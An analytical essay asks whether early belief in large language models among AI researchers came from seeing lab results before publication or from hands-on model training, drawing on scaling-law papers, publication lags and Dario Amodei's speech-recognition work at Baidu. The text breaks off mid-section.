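# Lab access and hands-on machine learning experience as explanations for early belief in large language models

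## Who changed their minds about language models, and two explanations of why some did so early

Large language models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In the 2010s most people who worried about advanced AI did not expect systems of this kind to matter much, and they changed their minds at very different times. Being late was normal: progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts, according to the AI newsletter Planned Obsolescence. But a few people concerned with AI safety had reoriented their work around deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) or around language models years earlier. Dario Amodei oversaw language model research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. Paul Christiano finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, went to OpenAI, and eventually ran its language model alignment team, as his interviewer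 Daniel Filan recounts. Jan Leike, another researcher with a theoretical background, worked on alignment at DeepMind and then at OpenAI. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what people want.)

People usually give one of two explanations for why some people believed in large language models early. One is that they worked where they could see results such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 before publication. The other is that they had trained models themselves and so interpreted the same results differently. Publishing the results a few months later would have let everyone else catch up if the difference was early access, but not if it was experience.

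### Language models, loss and scale

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from the text before it. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, an algorithm runs the network over a very large general collection of text and adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to lower its average loss, a measure of how badly it predicts. At each point, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 3 bits for a probability of one eighth.

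In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern describes how a model's text improves as its loss falls. An untrained network needs 8 bits for each character. After learning how often letters and spaces occur, it needs about 5, and after learning spelling and punctuation, it needs 3 or 4. At around 2, its sentences begin to make sense. After that, the loss barely falls while the text keeps improving. Always getting "he" and "she" right, rather than guessing at random, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, but any human reader would notice the difference.

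In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 8 million web pages, that wrote coherent paragraphs and could attempt rough translations or summaries without training for either task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3 in May 2020. GPT-3 was much the same kind of network, with 175 billion parameters, but it was better than earlier models at few-shot learning. In few-shot learning, the user puts some examples of a task into the input, typically 10 to 100, and the model does the next one with no change to its parameters. The examples might be English sentences with their French translations. On a test of answering questions in conversation, GPT-2 had scored 55, and GPT-3 scored 85 when given examples. GPT-3 still did poorly on other tests,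 including one about whether one statement follows from another.

Between the two models, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted a scaling law, a formula that gives a model's loss from its size, its data or its training compute. For size, with plenty of data, the formula is

$$L(N) = (N_c/N)^{0.076}$$

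where *N* is the number of parameters and *N<sub>c</sub>* is a fitted constant. Doubling the size multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Making the model a hundred times larger multiplies it by about 0.70.

However, the formula predicts only the loss. Nobody could tell from the curve whether a 30% lower loss would enable a model to do arithmetic or only improve its grammar. Brown and colleagues called it plausible that few-shot learning would improve with scale, and trained GPT-3 to test this. So two people could accept every number in the scaling paper and still disagree about what a larger model would be able to do.

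### The theorists outside the laboratories

The best-known outside theorists worked at or near the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. They studied agent foundations, which is mathematical research on idealised reasoning agents. Soares and Fallenstein set out the research programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014). They pictured future AI as an agent that pursues goals in a world it is part of. Nobody had a working design for such a system, so they looked for problems that would face "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system", whether it arrived in ten years or a hundred. They also held that in safety-critical work, certain theoretical insights have to come before the application.

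Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. Claude Shannon had described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. Nobody could build it, but the description made clear what practical programs were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent description for general intelligence. One of their open problems concerns an agent whose goal is to maximise the amount of diamond, defined as an arrangement of atoms. The problem is how to locate those atoms in the agent's model of the world if its best model is quantum mechanics. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) were still surveying problems of this kind in *Embedded Agency*, the same month OpenAI announced GPT-2.

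MIRI meant its programme to hold for any design, so none of this was a prediction that neural networks would fail. Nor did MIRI ignore machine learning altogether. In a July 2016 note added to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), it explained that it was renaming the agenda to distinguish it from another, on advanced machine learning systems, that it would pursue in parallel.

Someone's choice of research may also reflect how hard they think alignment is, which is another reason not to infer their forecast from it. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, from August 2019, Christiano discussed "prosaic" AI, meaning advanced AI that resembles current systems and is built by scaling up known techniques, without new insight into intelligence. He thought it would be easier to align than MIRI thought, and he guessed that MIRI's researchers considered the task probably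 impossible. Someone who holds that view has a good reason to work on theory even if they fully expect deep learning to produce advanced AI first.

### Three beliefs that a person can hold separately

Stories about who was early tend to merge three claims:

- Deep learning could lead to general AI.
- Making simple networks much larger, with more data and compute, is most of what general intelligence requires. This is the scaling hypothesis.
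- Language models, as opposed to game-playing agents or robots, are the route.

People can hold one of these beliefs without the next. In 2020 Gwern judged, from outside, that DeepMind expected general AI to come from very large networks but thought researchers would first have to invent the right algorithms, more or less one brain function at a time. On this account, DeepMind believed in deep learning early but doubted the scaling hypothesis. Someone could also accept the scaling hypothesis but apply it to the wrong domain. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error to earn reward, produced the famous game-playing systems of the 2010s, and someone convinced by those systems might well have expected more compute to bring progress in simulated worlds rather than in text. Someone enthusiastic about language models could still think they were not enough on their own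 and might be one component of a larger system.

Some changes of mind fit none of the three exactly. In *On being wrong about AI*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he "updated, hard" during the pandemic. He updated on the empirical case that a generative AI revolution was imminent, which is more about timing and effects than about how to reach general intelligence. Each case therefore needs a particular belief and a date, because "he came round to language models" is too vague to test anything.

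### Access and hands-on experience

Access here means seeing a laboratory's results, or using its models, before they are public. It does not require a job at the laboratory. OpenAI thanked several outsiders, including the political scientist Allan Dafoe, for comments on drafts of the GPT-2 announcement. In May 2019 it was sharing the full model with selected partners while the public had a version less than a quarter of the size. Reading a draft, trying out the model and watching it train all count as access, but they provide different evidence.

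Hands-on experience means having trained, fine-tuned or experimented closely with neural networks oneself, inside a laboratory or not. (To fine-tune a model is to train it further on a smaller, more specific collection.) The two explanations are hard to pull apart because the people who train a laboratory's models are also the first to see what those models do. But all four combinations exist:

| | Hands-on experience | Little or no hands-on experience |
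|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Dario Amodei | Jack Clark |
| **No access** | Gwern | Scott Aaronson |

The table sorts people by what they had seen and done around the time GPT-3 was published, regardless of what they believed. Clark came to OpenAI from journalism, worked on policy, and was an author of the GPT-2 announcement. His placement is the least certain, because anyone who spends years among people who train models learns some of what they know. Gwern didn't belong to any laboratory but had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write poetry. Aaronson joined OpenAI only after he had changed his mind.

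### What each explanation predicts

A little probability theory shows where the two explanations part. An update is a change in how probable someone thinks a claim is, made in response to evidence, and Bayes' rule in its odds form gives its size:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

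Suppose someone gives the scaling hypothesis odds of 1:9, a probability of 10%. Then a much larger model turns out to have abilities that a smaller one lacked. This person thinks such a result is 90% likely if the hypothesis is true and 10% likely if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 9 and the new odds are 9:9, or 1:1. Access alone changes only when this update happens. A lab employee who sees the result in autumn reaches 1:1 a few months before an outsider who reads the paper in spring.

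Someone who has trained many networks and watched promising tricks stop working at larger sizes would find the result much harder to explain away. They might give it a 3% chance of occurring if the scaling hypothesis were false, rather than 10%. The likelihood ratio is then 30, and the odds go from 1:9 to 30:9, about 3.3:1, or 77%. Publication does not bring the two readers to agreement, because the same paper changes their beliefs by different amounts.

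Experience can also lower the ratio, and 30 is not necessarily the better number. Brown and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned model's benchmark scores may exaggerate its ability at the task. A practitioner who had seen that happen often might assign GPT-3's results a ratio of 2 and end at 2:9, or 18%. Hands-on experience explains early belief only if it tended to raise the ratio, which would need to be checked against people's actual careers.

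The next table tracks how a person's odds compare with those of an ordinary outsider, who starts at 1:9 and uses a ratio of 9. Each entry is the person's odds divided by the outsider's, so 1 means they agree.

| How the person differs from the outsider | Before the result | While only the laboratory knows it | After publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access only | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Experience only | 1 | 1 | 3.3 |
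| Access and experience | 1 | 30 | 3.3 |
| Higher starting odds only (1:3) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

This gives a test. If access is the whole story, disagreement should open while a result is secret and close once it is public. A gap that survives publication needs some other source. Experience is one candidate, but the bottom row is a warning, because a person who simply started out more optimistic looks almost the same afterwards as one who read the evidence differently. To tell them apart one has to know what both people thought beforehand. (And even then, the higher starting odds may themselves have come from experience with earlier models.)

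Publication rarely gives outsiders everything insiders had. OpenAI chose the GPT-2 samples in its announcement by hand, and acknowledged that a good one took a few tries. An employee could generate a hundred more to check how typical they were, but a reader in February 2019 had no access to the full model. Gwern argues that the GPT-3 paper and its benchmark graphs give no good feel for working with the model, and says the results drew public attention only after OpenAI let some outsiders use it. So it seems fairer to count time from when outsiders can try a model than from when they can read about it.

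A worse problem is that laboratories keep producing new results. Suppose that by the time the first result is public, the laboratory already has a second, also with a likelihood ratio of 9. The outsider has just reached odds of 1:1, and the insider is at 9:1. If the laboratory always stays one such result ahead, the insider's odds remain nine times the outsider's, even though the two would interpret any given result in the same way. A lasting gap in overall forecasts therefore does not refute the access explanation.

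One way around this problem is to compare what people said about the same published result, rather than their general outlook. Another is to look at people who had either access to secret lab results or experience training models, but not both. If they believed early, the advantage they lacked can't be the reason. Amodei had both, so his early belief alone is much weaker evidence for either explanation.

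## How long the labs knew their results before the public did

Access can explain early belief only while insiders had evidence that the public lacked. The publication lag is the time between a lab learning a result and publishing it. For a few well-known language models, the labs recorded both dates. For several others, the date of the newest training text sets an upper limit on the lag, because a lab can't train a model on web pages that don't exist yet.

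### The dates on record

Besides OpenAI's work, the table covers three Google models and two DeepMind models. The Google models are Meena, a chatbot; LaMDA, a later model for dialogue; and PaLM, a general language model with 540 billion parameters. The DeepMind models are Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, and Chinchilla, with 70 billion. All the internal dates come from documents that the laboratories published, not from anyone's recollection. "None established" means that the lag is unknown, not that it is zero.

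| Result | Internal date | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | None established | June 2018 | Unknown |
| GPT-2 | After December 2017 (age of training text) | February 2019; full model November 2019 | At most 14 months to the announcement |
| OpenAI's scaling laws | After October 2018 (age of training text) | January 2020 | At most 15 months |
| Meena | None established | January 2020 | Unknown |
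| GPT-3 | 2019 at the earliest (age of training text) | May 2020 | At most 16 months |
| Gopher | November–December 2020 | December 2021 | 12 months |
| LaMDA | None established | January 2022 | Unknown |
| Chinchilla | March 2022, but see below | March 2022 | Under a month on paper |
| PaLM | None established | April 2022 | Unknown |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | 7 months |

Gopher has the longest lag between training and publication that can be dated exactly. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) state in *Scaling Language Models* that they trained it for 920 hours in November and December 2020. Its model card, a standard summary sheet that developers attach to a model, is also dated December 2020. The paper came out a year later.

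That delay also hid what the labs were training. About three months after the GPT-3 paper, Gwern considered whether DeepMind or Google Brain was working on something comparable and decided that they probably lacked the conviction. As evidence, Gwern challenged readers to name one new dense model with even 17 billion parameters. DeepMind was training one with 280 billion before the end of 2020. Gwern may well have been right about DeepMind's views that summer, but anyone who kept drawing the same conclusion from the lack of announcements through 2021 was wrong, and no public evidence would have corrected them.

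According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI had since been evaluating it, attacking it to find its weaknesses, and adjusting it. OpenAI therefore probably spent most of the seven months before releasing it preparing a product, and its staff could use the model throughout.

The date on a model card may not show when a lab had its results, though. Chinchilla's card is dated March 2022, the month of publication, but that is probably when the document was released. Treating it as the date of the results would make the lag almost nothing. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) gave Chinchilla the same compute budget as Gopher, whose run took 38 days, and based its design on experiments with more than 400 smaller models. They can hardly have done all of that and written it up within one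 month. Gopher's date doesn't have this problem, because the Gopher paper separately states when the model was trained.

*LaMDA* (2022) reports that pretraining the largest model took 57.7 days but does not give the start date. Google had already demonstrated a version of LaMDA at its developer conference in May 2021, so for about eight months outsiders knew that the system existed but had no measurements of it.

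OpenAI's dates are vaguest for the results that matter most here. Kaplan and colleagues trained their models on web pages that Reddit users had linked to up to October 2018, and they mention that the earlier collection used for GPT-2 stopped at December 2017. The web text used for GPT-3 runs into 2019. These dates give only the longest possible lag between a result and its publication. The real lags could be much shorter, because researchers had to gather the text, clean it and run the experiments before they had any results, so a maximum of 15 months is compatible with an actual lag of three.

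### When outsiders could use the models

Some of the lags in the table are longer if measured to the date when outsiders could use the model, and GPT-2 is the best-known example. In February 2019, OpenAI published a paper describing four sizes of the model but released only the smallest, with about 120 million parameters, because it said it was worried about misuse such as the mass production of misleading news stories. It released a version with about 350 million parameters in May, one with about 770 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. For those nine months, outsiders other than OpenAI's selected partners knew what the full model could do only from a paper and some samples.

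OpenAI never released GPT-3's parameters. In June 2020 it opened a service that let a limited group of outsiders send text to the model, and it kept a waiting list until November 2021. A well-connected programmer waited a few weeks after the paper to try GPT-3 directly, but one at the back of the queue could have waited 18 months, which is longer than any exact lag in the table.

The model cards for DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla both name DeepMind researchers as the intended users and state, "We will not make this model available publicly." Outsiders eventually learned the models' scores on many tests, but they never got to explore the models themselves. By the stricter measure of public access, the lag for these two models never ended.

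### What insiders saw

For the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI trained eight models of increasing size, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues then plotted loss against training compute, and added six tiny models to the graph, the smallest with only 100,000 parameters. On logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies a quantity by the same factor, the best results at each level of compute lie close to a straight line. The fitted formula is

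$$L(C) = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048}$$

where *L* is the loss and *C* is the compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. GPT-3 took about 3,640 of them, which gives

$$L(3{,}640) = 2.57 \times 3{,}640^{-0.048} \approx 2.57 \times 0.675 \approx 1.73$$

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.048</sup>, or about 0.895, lowering it by roughly 10% to 1.55. Each further factor of ten lowers the remaining loss by roughly another 10%. To halve the loss along this curve, a laboratory would need nearly two million times as much compute.

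The loss of 1.73 is measured in nats, the unit that comes from using natural logarithms. Raising *e* to the power of the loss gives the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a guesser just as uncertain. That number is about 5.7 for GPT-3 and would be about 4.7 for the model with ten times the compute.

Kaplan and colleagues had also found that the design of the network made little difference. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers, the shape OpenAI had used for GPT-2. This may have been the more striking result for someone who had spent years looking for better designs, since it suggested that size mattered far more than layout.

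Lab employees saw these results one at a time. Each larger model could have broken the trend, but none did. Kaplan and colleagues also reported that the early part of a training run roughly predicts the loss after much longer training, so staff could tell whether a big run was on course well before it ended. A reader of the finished paper sees all the results at once and might reasonably suspect that the researchers chose a favorable curve after seeing the data.

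The earlier paper is a good answer to that suspicion. In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published their own formula for loss as a function of compute, having trained nothing larger than 1.5 billion parameters:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1 \times 10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

The earlier formula gives a loss of 1.76 at GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, within 2% of the 1.73 from the later fit. The agreement is partly luck, because the earlier formula assumes compute is used with ideal efficiency and the two papers measured loss on different text. Still, an outsider could have calculated GPT-3's approximate loss four months before OpenAI announced the model.

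### How far the loss fell between GPT-2 and GPT-3

A mix-up of units has made the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 look larger than it was. Gwern gives GPT-2 a loss of about 3.3 and GPT-3 a loss of about 1.73, and concludes that GPT-3 halved the loss. But the first figure is the base-2 logarithm of 10, so it is in bits, while the second comes from OpenAI's formula and is in nats. A nat is about 1.44 bits, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

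The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.30. Kaplan and colleagues' formula relating loss to model size also gives 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is some evidence that they and Gwern are describing the same quantity.

| | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in nats | 2.30 | 1.73 | 25% |
| Both in bits | 3.32 | 2.50 | 25% |
| Gwern's comparison | 3.32 (bits) | 1.73 (nats) | 48% |

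Even the 25% is approximate, because OpenAI tested the two models on different collections of text. Gwern asked what another fall of about 30% in the loss might bring, given how much had come from a fall of 50%. With consistent units, GPT-3's new abilities came with a fall of only about 25%, and a thousandfold increase in compute would lower the loss by another 28%, to 1.24. The mistake overstated the past improvement and so made the next one look smaller by comparison, when it would be slightly larger.

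### What nobody could read off the curve

The curve predicts only the loss, so a skill could appear that the curve did not predict. In LAMBADA, one of the tests in the GPT-3 paper, a model must supply the last word of a passage, and the right answer depends on the whole passage. Brown and colleagues presented it as a fill-in-the-blank exercise with a few worked examples. The examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20% but raised the largest model's by 10%. The loss showed no unusual change at the model size where the examples began to help.

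Gwern knew of nobody who had made a numerical prediction that these abilities would emerge where they did. The standard test scores were not much help in predicting it either. Gwern thought a reader might have seen what was coming from the results on learning from examples, but only if they already considered that ability important.

DeepMind's unpublished results were more mixed. Rae and colleagues tested Gopher and its smaller relatives on 152 tasks and found that scale helped most with reading comprehension, fact-checking and recognising toxic language, and less with logical and mathematical reasoning. On a set of four-choice exam questions, Gopher got 83.9% right in high-school government and politics but 23.7% in high-school mathematics, where random guessing would get 25%. For all of 2021, anyone at DeepMind who doubted that language models could learn to reason had private evidence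 for that view, so early access didn't necessarily push people towards belief.

The insiders were also wrong about how to divide compute between model size and training text. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times as much text. Most of the largest models that followed were therefore trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and text should grow at the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for a bit more than three times as much of each. To test this, they built Chinchilla, with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its training text. Chinchilla used about the same compute to train and beat Gopher on almost every task. It scored 31.9% on the high-school mathematics questions.

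The error came from the training schedule. Training makes large adjustments to a network at first and smaller ones later, and a run gives its best result when this schedule ends at the same time as the text. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule length for all their models. To see what a smaller amount of text would achieve, they looked at the loss partway through, before the models had had their final small adjustments. The models therefore seemed worse than they would have with a shorter schedule, which contributed to the conclusion that a laboratory should spend extra compute mainly on size. For over two years, people who had seen the curves early worked from the same mistaken advice as people who had read about them in January 2020.

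### The evidence outsiders already had

Well before GPT-3, there was a fair amount of public evidence that scale brought predictable gains. In December 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*. They measured how error falls as training data grows in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, and found power laws, the same kind of formula that OpenAI later fitted to its language models. Researchers still treat it as a founding paper on scaling, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) cites it alongside work from OpenAI and DeepMind.

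In May 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI published *AI and Compute*, which showed that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012. Readers could see that much bigger runs were affordable, because someone was already paying for them. GPT-3 later used only about twice the compute that OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing system.

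In February 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 paper added a small scaling curve, based on models of four sizes spanning a factor of about 13. Performance at predicting text improved with each increase in size, though four models are limited evidence, and even the largest model could have learned more from its training text. Over the following year, other groups announced models with 8 billion, 11 billion and 17 billion parameters.

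In January 2020, the same month that OpenAI published its scaling laws, Google Brain published a link between a model's loss and how people rated its conversation. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters. People judged whether each reply made sense and was specific to what had come before. Meena scored 72%, or 79% with some extra filtering, while humans scored 86%. Across versions of the model, better next-token prediction correlated strongly with better ratings, and the researchers thought they might reach the human score if they could just keep improving prediction.

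By February 2020 an outsider could know that loss fell predictably with scale, that models with lower loss conversed better, and that far larger runs were possible. Yet people who looked carefully at this evidence could still conclude that scaling was running out. Gwern had expected a next model of roughly 100 billion parameters, but thought the performance of Meena and several other recent models suggested the curves were beginning to bend. *Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk et al., 2020) noted that doubling the size of the largest models had added only 1.5% on LAMBADA, and argued that continuing to expand hardware and data was not the way forward.

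GPT-3 settled the narrow question about LAMBADA within weeks. It scored 76% without examples and 86% with them, when the previous best was 68%. More surprisingly, a version of GPT-3 with only 2.7 billion parameters, given examples, did better than the 17-billion-parameter model whose small gain had looked like a plateau. The apparent slowdown was therefore at least partly due to how researchers posed the task. Outsiders had little chance of discovering that from a table of scores, but someone who could try different prompts on a large model had a much better chance. Access and hands-on experience would have worked together in this case.

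### Months against years

The disagreement over LAMBADA ended at about the time of publication, as the access explanation predicts. The broader disagreement lasted much longer, and language models still surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023, two or three years after the GPT-3 paper and up to four after GPT-2. The longest exact lag in the table is only 12 months, and no upper limit exceeds 16. OpenAI had even dropped the waiting list for GPT-3 by the end of 2021.

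The remaining possibility is that insiders always stayed one result ahead. How much this could explain depends on how much better the unpublished results were. Through 2021, DeepMind had Gopher while the public had the GPT-3 paper. Gopher used at most about twice GPT-3's compute, and on OpenAI's scaling curve, doubling compute lowers the loss by 3%. LaMDA used 13% more compute than GPT-3, which lowers the loss by less than 1%. These comparisons are crude because the laboratories used different training text, and Gopher did beat the best published language models on about 81% of the tasks where Rae and colleagues could compare them. Even so, a DeepMind employee in 2021 did not have very different evidence from somebody who had read the GPT-3 paper and tried the model.

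GPT-4 was a far bigger secret, but it came too late to explain why Amodei, Christiano and Leike changed the direction of their careers. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022, years after all three had done so.

OpenAI had to decide to build GPT-3 before it had any results from the model, so seeing those results early can't explain the decision. The training run cost about $5 million, by the estimate that Gwern cites. Early access to the scaling curves could explain the decision, since those were private for up to 15 months. But the curves were public from January 2020, and other organisations with plenty of money did not rush to act on them. Gwern quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, on why neural networks in general took so long to succeed. Sutskever says that the ideas were around, but people lacked data, compute and the conviction that combining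 them would work. If he is right about language models too, the people at OpenAI who backed GPT-3 had that conviction before they had their best evidence, and a publication lag can't account for it.

Access still explains some of the early belief in large language models. In 2019, someone at OpenAI could have known about the scaling curves for several months, perhaps most of the year, while outsiders were still arguing over samples of GPT-2's writing. Choosing a research direction in mid-2019 would have been quite different with that knowledge. It is much harder to see how the same head start could explain why two people disagreed in 2022.

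### Restricted models in 2026

By 2026, restricted access as well as delay can keep the public from knowing what a lab knows. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of current models and their habits of speech, reports that Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names. Fable 5.1 is the general version. Mythos 5.1 has modified safety constraints, and Anthropic restricts who can use it. The public can therefore form a good impression of the model's general ability without waiting. But people without access to Mythos 5.1 cannot see how it behaves on the requests that the modified constraints affect, and they won't be able to for as long as Anthropic keeps the restriction, whatever it publishes.

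It has also become harder to tell which model an outsider was using on a given day. With GPT-2, it was enough to know which of the four sizes the person had downloaded. The review warns that the name programmers use to call a model may not always refer to the same set of parameters. On 25 September 2026, for example, the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced the model behind one of its services without changing the name. Anyone trying to date a person's change of mind about today's models may therefore need to know when the person used a model as well as its name.

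## What Dario Amodei learned from training models

Dario Amodei began to notice the effects of scale before OpenAI existed, while working on speech recognition at Baidu. Baidu published the main results in December 2015, more than three years before GPT-2. Early access to language models can't explain what he learned there, so his career is the strongest case for hands-on experience as an explanation for early belief in them.

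Most of Amodei's account comes from interviews he gave between 2023 and 2026, when he was running Anthropic and some of the events were more than ten years old. Papers written around the time of the events support parts of his account, but they record a team's results, not what individual members believed.

### A biologist builds a speech recogniser

Amodei studied physics as an undergraduate. In the conversation *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), he recalls reading the futurist Ray Kurzweil near the end of his degree and deciding that AI was promising, though none of the methods of the time excited him. He went into neuroscience instead. *The Making of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (Kantrowitz, 2025) reports that he measured signals from the retina at Princeton and then studied proteins around tumours at Stanford. He changed fields after AlexNet, a neural network whose 2012 image recognition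 results persuaded him that AI was starting to work. Those results were public and he came to them from another field, so lab access and machine learning experience do little to explain his first step towards deep learning.

Amodei joined Baidu's Silicon Valley lab in November 2014. The team was unsure how to judge an application from a biologist, but Greg Diamos, an early member, read some of his code and argued for hiring him.

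Amodei's task was to make the best speech recogniser he could. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, that he had tried the simplest experiments. He added layers to the network, trained it for longer, and gave it new data instead of repeated data, and each change helped in a consistent way. In 2024 he described these to another podcaster, Lex Fridman, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, as independent dials he could turn. He said he hadn't measured the effects precisely, and that he and his colleagues had only an informal sense that more of everything gave better results.

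The team did measure some of them. In *Deep Speech 2*, Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015) trained one network design on random samples of Baidu's English recordings. (Amodei's name comes first because the 34 authors are listed alphabetically.) They scored it by word error rate, roughly the number of mistakes per hundred words.

| Hours of speech | Error rate, ordinary recordings | Error rate, noisy recordings |
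|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.2 | 51.0 |
| 1,200 | 13.8 | 23.0 |
| 2,400 | 11.7 | 20.4 |
| 6,000 | 9.5 | 15.9 |
| 12,000 | 8.5 | 13.6 |

Amodei and colleagues described this as a power law in which ten times the data lowers the error rate by about 40%. That fits the step from 1,200 to 12,000 hours, but the previous step had cut errors by more than half. A sceptic could conclude from the same numbers that the gains were running out, since on ordinary recordings, doubling the data from 1,200 to 2,400 hours lowered the error rate by 16%, while doubling it from 6,000 to 12,000 lowered it by only 11%.

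A likely reason is that every network in the table had 68 million parameters, and a network of fixed size eventually stops improving with more data. Two years later Hestness and colleagues, also at Baidu, tested smaller versions of the same kind of speech network. One with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. In 2015 Amodei and colleagues had also found that increasing the size from 18 million to 100 million parameters lowered the error rate on ordinary recordings from 10.6 to 7.8 percent.

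Adding depth also seemed to reach a limit. The team kept the total at 38 million parameters and added more recurrent layers, which carry information along the recording. Going from five to seven of them raised the error rate very slightly, from 10.77% to 10.83%. The team then added batch normalisation, which rescales the signals passing between layers to keep the numbers in a manageable range. With it, the same change lowered the error rate from 9.8% to 9.5%, so the plateau had come from a fixable numerical problem.

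Amodei assumed that his finding was only about speech recognition, and he didn't know that other researchers weren't thinking the same way.

### From speech to other domains

Amodei met Ilya Sutskever shortly before OpenAI started. He told Patel that one of the first things Sutskever said to him was that the models "just want to learn". Amodei took this to mean that the pattern he had seen was general, and that a network would improve if researchers gave it good data and enough room and avoided numerical mistakes. The batch normalisation result is a small example of removing an obstacle to learning.

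Sutskever's remark contained no data, but Amodei says it enlightened him, presumably because he had spent months watching networks do what Sutskever described. He also told Fridman that Sutskever may have been the first person to hold this view. So part of Amodei's early belief came from a more experienced practitioner, rather than from a secret result or his own experiments.

After ten months at Google Brain, Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016. He says that between 2014 and 2017 he tried scaling on many problems and saw the same pattern each time, including in robotics and in Dota, a team strategy game that OpenAI was training networks to play. Many people considered robotics a counterexample because progress there was slow. Amodei thought progress was slow because robot data is hard to collect, and he saw the same pattern within the data that existed.

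Little published measurement supports this part of his account. His group at OpenAI extended its scaling laws from language to images, video and mathematics only in late 2020. But Hestness and colleagues published power laws for four domains in December 2017, so what he says he noticed informally is at least plausible.

Amodei was not certain that scaling would work. When he first heard experts argue that networks could learn grammar but never meaning, he assumed they were right. In 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei*, that even in 2019 he had given scaling only a 50/50 chance, though he thought it much more likely to work than other people did. He still acted on that belief, and OpenAI gave him 50% to 60% of its computing power to build GPT-3, according to Kantrowitz.

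### The Big Blob of Compute

Amodei set out his view in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He dates it to 2017, although other details he gives cast doubt on that date. He says it was about AI in general, at a time when game-playing, robotics and separate work on reasoning all seemed possible routes. He restated the hypothesis to Patel in 2026, saying that new methods and clever techniques don't matter very much and only a few things do. He thinks he listed seven. Most have a counterpart in the speech work.

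| What matters | Counterpart at Baidu |
|---|---|
| Raw compute | 8 or 16 graphics processors (GPUs) for each network |
| Quantity of data | Fewer errors at every step from 120 to 12,000 hours |
| Quality and breadth of data | The team suspected that variety of speakers, microphones and background noise mattered as much as hours |
| Length of training | One of the dials Amodei turned |
| An objective that can keep scaling | Matching transcripts, which somebody had to supply |
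| Normalisation and conditioning (two items) | Batch normalisation, which let deeper networks improve |

The objective is what a model is trained to do. Baidu's objective in speech recognition limited it to recordings with transcripts. A language model can train on any text, because the words it has to predict are already there.

The speech results also gave some support to the claim about cleverness. Baidu compared simple recurrent networks with a more elaborate kind that used gated recurrent units. The gated networks did better at smaller sizes, but at 100 million parameters the simple network made slightly fewer errors and trained faster. The simple network also had more layers, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of its simpler design.

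The hypothesis fits more outcomes than it seems to. Batch normalisation and the transformer, the network design behind the GPT models, were both clever techniques. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that the slope of improvement would have been different with older recurrent designs. He can count such inventions as removing obstacles, but then he can also blame any plateau on an obstacle that nobody has found yet. He did say that if a much bigger model turned out no better and every change of architecture failed, he would suspect next-word prediction, because it might give too little weight to the rare tokens that matter most.

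### Why he settled on language

Amodei already had an abstract argument for training models to predict text. To finish "two plus two equals", a model has to be able to do some arithmetic. Suppose that in a story Mary leaves an object in a room and Chuck removes it while she isn't looking. To predict what Mary will think, a model has to keep track of what she knows.

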